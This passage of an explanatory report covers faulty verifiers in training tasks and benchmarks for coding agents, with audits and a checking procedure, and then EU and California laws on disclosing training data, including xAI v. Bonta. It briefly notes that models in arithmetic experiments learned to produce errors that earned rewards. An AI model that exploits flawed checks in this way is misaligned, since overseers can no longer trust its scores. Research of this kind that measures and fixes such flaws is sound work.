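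The model also adapted little to the tests it did face. Rewards on the affected tasks fell by about 13 points, but they fell by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the earlier runs. In the two runs they could compare, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the earlier model would have. The new tests would have rejected about 19% of the earlier model's passing patches on these tasks throughout training, so wrong patches weren't becoming more common. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, models quickly learned to produce the errors that earned rewards.

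Finally, the benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score higher.

### How far to trust the audit

Two of the researchers checked 105 items without knowing the audit's verdicts. For 45 checks that the audit had found at fault, they judged whether the issue or the repository settled what each check required. Both said that neither did for all eight checks from never-solved tasks and 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks, or 33 in total. Of 30 checks from cleared tasks, one researcher said this of three and the other of one. Of 15 patches that the audit had called false positives, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12.

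The verdicts are therefore least reliable for the sometimes-solved tasks, which matter most in training. If about a third of the tasks judged faulty in that group are actually sound, the true share of faulty tasks is closer to 13% than 20%. Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld also gives 13%. By that stricter count, 68% of never-solved tasks are faulty, so the two groups still differ widely.

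Running an alternative fix proves that the tests reject it, but a model had to judge whether the fix was a fair reading of the issue. In most tasks, the model that wrote the fix was the only judge. The audit looked for false negatives only in tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it. Its count of false positives includes only patches that broke existing behaviour, not incomplete fixes. The training results come from one model, one agent program and one collection, over 80 training steps.

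### Arctic-SWE and stronger tests

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gain from stronger tests. Its researchers took 21,099 tasks from three other collections, and 17,861 of the tasks passed the usual admission check. For these, an AI agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct but unusual ones, then scored them with the verifier used in training. It judged the tests too loose in 5,351 tasks (30.0%) and too restrictive in 3,143 (17.6%). The team removed these and other faulty tasks, rewrote the issue in 1,233 more, and kept 7,500.

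The 17.6% is hard to compare with SWE-Gym's 55% because the collections differ and the faults were counted differently. Each task in Arctic-SWE received only one verdict, so a task with both faults counted once, and the 1,233 tasks with incomplete issues were counted separately.

In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model did better at all five measurement points when trained on the 7,500 selected tasks than when trained on 7,500 others. The agent had rejected most of the others, so this gap is probably larger than the gain from cleaning an ordinary mixture of tasks.

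The comparison of tests is more informative because both runs used the same 4,889 tasks, whose original tests the agent had judged too loose. The model scored 59.1 on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps with strengthened tests, but never scored above 55.5 in 350 steps with the original ones. The difference is larger than the roughly 2 points by which runs of the same recipe varied in the team's other experiments, but it is based on only one run for each set of tests.

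Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

| | SWE-Gym audit | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with stronger tests | 143 of 512 | Nearly all of 4,889 |
| Errors the new tests target | Damage to existing behaviour | Partial fixes and shortcuts as well |
| Safeguard against new false negatives | Tests must accept other passing patches | Tests must accept the reference fix, and the agent had instructions to add only fair checks |
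| Runs per training set | Three | One |

The first two rows seem the most important. If most rewards in a set come from loose tests, tightening those tests changes much more of what the model learns than if only a few do. An incomplete fix also leaves the issue unresolved, so rewarding it may do more harm than rewarding a fix with a side effect few users would notice. Nobody has tested this directly. A useful experiment would strengthen the tests for different shares of the same tasks, with several runs at each share.

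### Faults in the benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are built in the same way as training tasks and have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude faulty tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and unrequested features in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other problems.

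Those 138 tasks were the hardest for the model, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 were still faulty after careful human screening.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited its 731 public tasks too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published that July, reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The causes were overly strict tests, missing requirements, tests that covered too little and misleading instructions. The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little, which engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of tasks and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

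In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, described a repaired version. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

| Main cause | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
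| Other | 15 | 6 |

Half of the 66% total concerns the grading setup, often a script that ran more tests than it needed to. Without the first and last rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's 30%. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits. They rejected the complaint in 45 of these tasks, so a team shouldn't discard tasks on a model's suspicion alone.

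### Other kinds of agent task

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends this evidence beyond bug fixes. Its researchers made solutions that they knew to be right or wrong and ran the official verifiers of several benchmarks on them:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | Usually missing or loose checks |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 57 of 146 | Checks too coarse to separate right from wrong attempts |
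| DeepSWE (software) | 36 of 106 | Tests accept an incomplete fix |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 72 of 500 | A model judge changes its verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 33 | Tests overlook a stated requirement |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 3 of 39 | Tests overlook a stated requirement |

The MCP-Atlas judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer in 47 tasks. For the last two benchmarks, the table counts only tasks whose environments worked in the study. The rates aren't comparable across rows, because the researchers used different methods for different benchmarks.

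Most of the faults that Veritas reported made verifiers too lenient, whereas the SWE-Gym audit found many verifiers that were too strict, partly because the two teams looked for different things. Veritas also checked 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the reference fix, an empty patch and the reference fix with a line missing. The tests gave the expected verdicts on all but two tasks, whose results were unstable. None of the three patches was a different correct fix, so this check could not have found the overly strict tests that OpenAI's engineers reported.

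Having a model write the verifier doesn't yet ensure that a task rewards the right behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers written with the Veritas system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### A checking procedure for a limited budget

Model fees for the SWE-Gym audit came to at least $1.30 per task, a small sum beside the hundreds or thousands of dollars a task can cost to buy and train on. People's time is scarcer. Suppose a team has 1,000 mined tasks and 80 hours of an engineer's time. The counts and times below are invented, except where they come from the audits:

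1. Run the hidden tests three times on the old code and three times with the reference fix. Remove tasks that give a wrong or changing result. Say 950 remain.
2. Have the model that will be trained attempt each task eight times, and save every patch and the result of every test. Suppose it never solves 350 tasks, sometimes solves 400 and always solves 200. Start with the 400, because they will produce nearly all the updates.
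3. Ask a strong model to compare each check in the hidden tests with the issue. In the SWE-Gym audit, one model's rating alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. At SWE-Gym's rate, about 80 of the 400 tasks would be faulty.
4. For each suspect task, have an agent write a different fix and run the tests on it. The engineer then decides whether the rejected fix was a fair reading of the issue. At half an hour each, 80 tasks take 40 hours.
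5. Remove the confirmed tasks. Repair them only if too few are left, since most repairs in the SWE-Gym audit failed. A repair should state the required behaviour without revealing the solution, and someone who hasn't seen the reference fix should be able to pass the tests from the new text alone.
6. Spend 20 hours reading 80 random patches that passed, to estimate how many are wrong. If a quarter are, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. When many are wrong, tighten the tests, and try each new test on other correct patches before using it.
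7. Spend the last 20 hours on 40 random tasks that the model cleared in step 3, to see what it missed.
8. If there is money for training runs, compare the checked tasks with the same number of unchecked ones of similar difficulty, using several runs and unseen tasks. Training rewards can't settle the question. In the SWE-Gym study, the set without never-solved tasks earned the highest training rewards but did no better than the original set on average.
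9. Save each verdict with the patch that supports it. Return to the 350 unsolved tasks when more time is available, and repeat the check for a stronger model, which will sometimes solve tasks that this one never did.

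## Publishing what the law requires about training data

A team can keep its data records private unless a law requires it to publish some of them. The European Union and California now have such laws, which cover most of the leading models. Japan issued a non-binding code on the subject in August 2026.

### What the two laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. It requires anyone who puts such a model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form to fill in.

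The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source models are not exempt. The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
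|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name and link of every large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
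| User data | Which of the developer's services supplied it |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else, such as labels the developer commissioned | A description in words |

The developer must also state which of three broad size ranges the data falls into, describe the languages in the data, and explain how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It doesn't have to list individual works or give the proportions of the data mix. The Commission presents these limits as a balance between the public's interest in the data and developers' trade secrets.

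The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics:

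- their sources or owners
- how they serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain
- the types of data or labels
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
- when the data was collected
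- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California provides no template, so developers decide how much to write on each topic.

### Two summaries compared with the template

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) both follow the EU template's headings:

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 |
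|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, without a link or dates | None named, only public sources on the internet |
| Licences from rights holders | "Other", with a note about partnerships | Yes, for text and images |
| Crawler | GPTBot, designed to respect robots.txt | "xAI Web Crawler", with no mention of robots.txt |
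| Dates of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Top 10% of domains | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only |
| Users' prompts to the model | No, but yes for services such as ChatGPT | Yes |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | "Grok" and unnamed internal models |
| Removal of illegal content | May include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers |

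The most important omission is the list of domains. A company that crawled 15.9 million domains, the number in C4, would have to name about 1.6 million of them. Both companies instead describe categories such as research repositories, government resources and community sites, in nearly the same words and order. Their descriptions of the languages in the data are identical.

Some answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI says crawling began in March 2013, but the company was founded in 2015, so either someone else began the crawling or the date refers to the age of the pages. OpenAI also writes that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August 2026, but gives no end date for the rest.

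The size bands reveal little. Maynard, who compiles a dataset of these summaries, points out that the top band has no upper limit, so Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 fall in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters.

### OpenAI's statement for California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It touches on nearly all twelve topics, but very briefly:

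| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data; no names |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data may be protected, and some is in the public domain |
| Bought or licensed | Partners give access to some data; no mention of purchases or licences |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
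| Processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Dates of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use | 2021 |

The 2018 date is five years later than the EU summary's start date for crawling. The two documents may define collection differently, but neither explains the gap.

A company can follow the law's list more closely without giving more detail. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings that match the statute, but under "sources and owners" it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings were similarly general.

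### What a reader can learn

Suppose the plumber who explained how to bleed a radiator wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on that answer. The EU summary lists Common Crawl, which publishes dated collections of web pages, but OpenAI doesn't say which collections it used. Even if the plumber found the page in one of them, the model might not have been trained on it. The Olmo team, for example, kept text from only about one web document in 80.

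A copy in someone else's merged dataset would be even harder to trace. The template counts a public dataset as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type the developer used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, far more than would be in the 2.4 million rows of the merged dataset that contained the plumber's answer. The forum's owner does learn the name of OpenAI's crawler and can block its future visits.

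Someone who has used ChatGPT can learn from the form that OpenAI may train on their conversations, and where to opt out. But they have to read past the first answer in that section, where OpenAI ticks "No" for data from interactions with the model. OpenAI may have taken "the model" to mean only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release. Someone whose name appears on other people's web pages can learn only that OpenAI tries to reduce personal information in its data.

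The summary gives a safety researcher one useful fact, the names of three teacher models. If one of them turned out to have a harmful trait, the researcher would know that GPT-6 Astra had trained on its outputs. The summary doesn't include the teachers' instructions, the amount of data from each, or any way to check for benchmark questions.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this a specification gap, because the required disclosures don't match the goals that lawmakers give for them. They worked out the least a developer would have to disclose for each goal:

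| Goal | Least disclosure needed |
|---|---|
| Choose a product that doesn't use personal data | A statement about personal data |
| Find out whether your own name or work is in the data | A yes-or-no answer about a particular item |
| Check whether test questions are in the data | A yes-or-no answer about a particular item |
| Judge how well the data represents a group | A large random sample, or all the data |
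| Choose a product whose data workers were paid fairly | Details of who did the work and for what pay |

AB 2013 requires the statement about personal data. Neither law requires developers to provide any of the others.

### Where agent data fits

The Commission's notice covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, but it doesn't mention agents, environments or trajectories. A developer therefore has to decide which field each kind of data belongs in:

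| Data | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories from a teacher model | Synthetic data, with the teacher's name if it is on the market | Covered as a dataset, and perhaps as synthetic data |
| Demonstrations by paid workers | Other sources | Covered as a dataset |
| Tasks built from public code | Public datasets or crawled data | Covered as a dataset |
| The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | No clear field | Unclear |
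| Scores from a model that acts as verifier | Synthetic data, as AI feedback | Unclear |
| Test scripts and environments | No clear field | Unclear |
| Questions used only for testing | Not covered | Covered, because "train" includes testing |

These placements are interpretations of the two texts, and no regulator or court has confirmed them. The largest gap in the EU template is the text a model generates in its own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The synthetic-data field concerns the outputs of "another AI model", and the size estimate describes the data before training starts, so a developer could generate billions of tokens of these attempts without having to count them.

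California defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This definition is a better fit for a model that rewrites forum answers than for one that repairs software. But trajectories saved for fine-tuning are still a dataset, so the law's other disclosure topics apply to them.

The EU's synthetic-data field also excludes models that only clean or enrich data, for example by captioning images. A developer can therefore use a model to filter its whole corpus without naming that model in the field.

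OpenAI's summary mentions synthetic examples for coding and reasoning, and data on office work from experienced professionals. Neither OpenAI's summary nor xAI's mentions agent tasks or environments, although developers spend heavily on them.

### How many developers comply

The leading developers did not publish the required summaries until they could be fined. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only short descriptions with the models they released in the months after the duty began. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) could assess only five summaries, mostly from open-source projects. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, scored highest, which suggests that a company like OpenAI or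 Google could also produce a good summary.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No developer had named the websites it crawled. The summaries were also hard to find, although the Commission requires developers to publish them in a clearly visible place and wherever they distribute the model.

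A later count, in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The proportion found has barely changed, at about two-thirds each time, because developers keep releasing models. Chinese developers have improved: in August only MiniMax had a summary, and now ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent do too. AIAL has graded 64 of the summaries:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
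|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Grok 4.5 received a C for both. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, describes the grading method. But the grades are the judgment of one research group, which campaigns for fuller disclosure. The group's list of missing summaries is also preliminary, since one summary may cover several models. The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to AIAL, and its findings will be more authoritative.

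Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what developers disclose, whether or not a law requires it. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the index's December 2025 edition found training data was still among the least transparent aspects of AI systems. Developers were particularly secretive about how they acquired data and what it was like. That edition came out before either law was being enforced, so it can't show the laws' effects.

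Enforcement looks weaker in California. AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. But a candid summary could help a copyright owner bring a case like the one against Anthropic, so a developer might reasonably decide that it risks less money by saying little.

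Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels, which campaigners for AI transparency often cite as an example to follow. In 1994, US regulators found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and they later stopped checking random samples. Training data is harder to check than food, because an outsider usually can't tell from a model's answers what it was trained on.

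### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint, which calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public, so forcing it to describe them takes its property. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In a later brief it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

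California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which courts review less strictly than other compelled speech. The state says they help people compare AI systems and understand where a system's biases might come from. It also points out that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to reveal.

Outside groups have filed briefs in support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. A company choosing software for a regulated industry, for instance, may want to know whether the training data could expose it to lawsuits. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about these systems, and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly.

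Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary protection, not the constitutional questions.

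xAI has a point about vagueness. AB 2013 asks for the "sources or owners" of datasets without saying whether "the public internet" is a sufficient answer. The trade-secret claim depends partly on how a court reads that phrase. A full recipe would be valuable to a rival, since the Olmo team trained many small models just to choose its mix. But AB 2013 accepts sizes in general ranges, and descriptions as broad as OpenAI's would give a competitor very little. xAI has already told the EU when it crawled the web and what kinds of site it used.

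### Lists of every work

Many rights holders want to know whether a developer used their particular works. Only the developer knows what is in the data, and a summary gives an owner too little evidence to begin a claim. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let copyright owners obtain a list of their materials from a developer, and sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they received neither a list nor a notice.

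The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the bill. It argued that small developers could not identify every copyrighted work in their data, partly because software can't easily search the official registration records. It said only the largest companies could afford to try, so the bill would strengthen their position. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that OpenAI also asked lawmakers not to require such disclosures. OpenAI's lawyer said that AI companies were increasingly working with copyright holders, and that the state should focus on specific uses such as deepfakes.

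Answering a question about one website is much easier than listing every work, because the owner supplies the address and the developer only has to search its crawl records. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer such questions about domains missing from their published list. Neither OpenAI nor xAI offers to do so in its summary.

A "no" would be reliable only if the developer had kept the addresses through every merge. Even then, the dataset might contain a copy of the work from another site. An outsider would need access to the data to confirm the answer.

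### Why lists of contents leave out decisions

Orr, who with Crawford interviewed dataset makers, doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset but not why someone chose it, so it gives people little to challenge. Web crawlers, for example, follow rules about which pages to fetch first. Earlier research that Orr cites found that these rules can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. A list of domains would show which sites were collected but not the rule that favoured some of them.

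C4's makers could truthfully have written only that they filtered Common Crawl for quality and safety, and OpenAI and xAI use almost exactly those words. Readers would not then have learned what C4's word list removed or why the team kept it.

The Commission deliberately left these decisions out of the EU template. The template's field on illegal content excludes "data selection practices", and the Commission treats a developer's exact curation methods as confidential. Even a summary that fully follows the template would therefore omit most of what a decision log contains.

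A newspaper that wants to know whether a company crawled its site still needs the list of domains, which the company's reasons for its choices can't replace. Reasons are also easier to embellish than facts, and Orr notes that existing documentation tends to turn a messy process into a tidy story afterwards. Requiring developers to explain every choice could produce more of these stories unless they had to write each explanation when they made the choice.

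Shen and colleagues add that even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem they call the impact gap. They cite research showing that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. The disclosures would be more useful to a regulator that could also demand the underlying records, including a sample of what the filters removed. Developers can already use optional fields in the EU template to publish their thresholds and the amount each filter removed.
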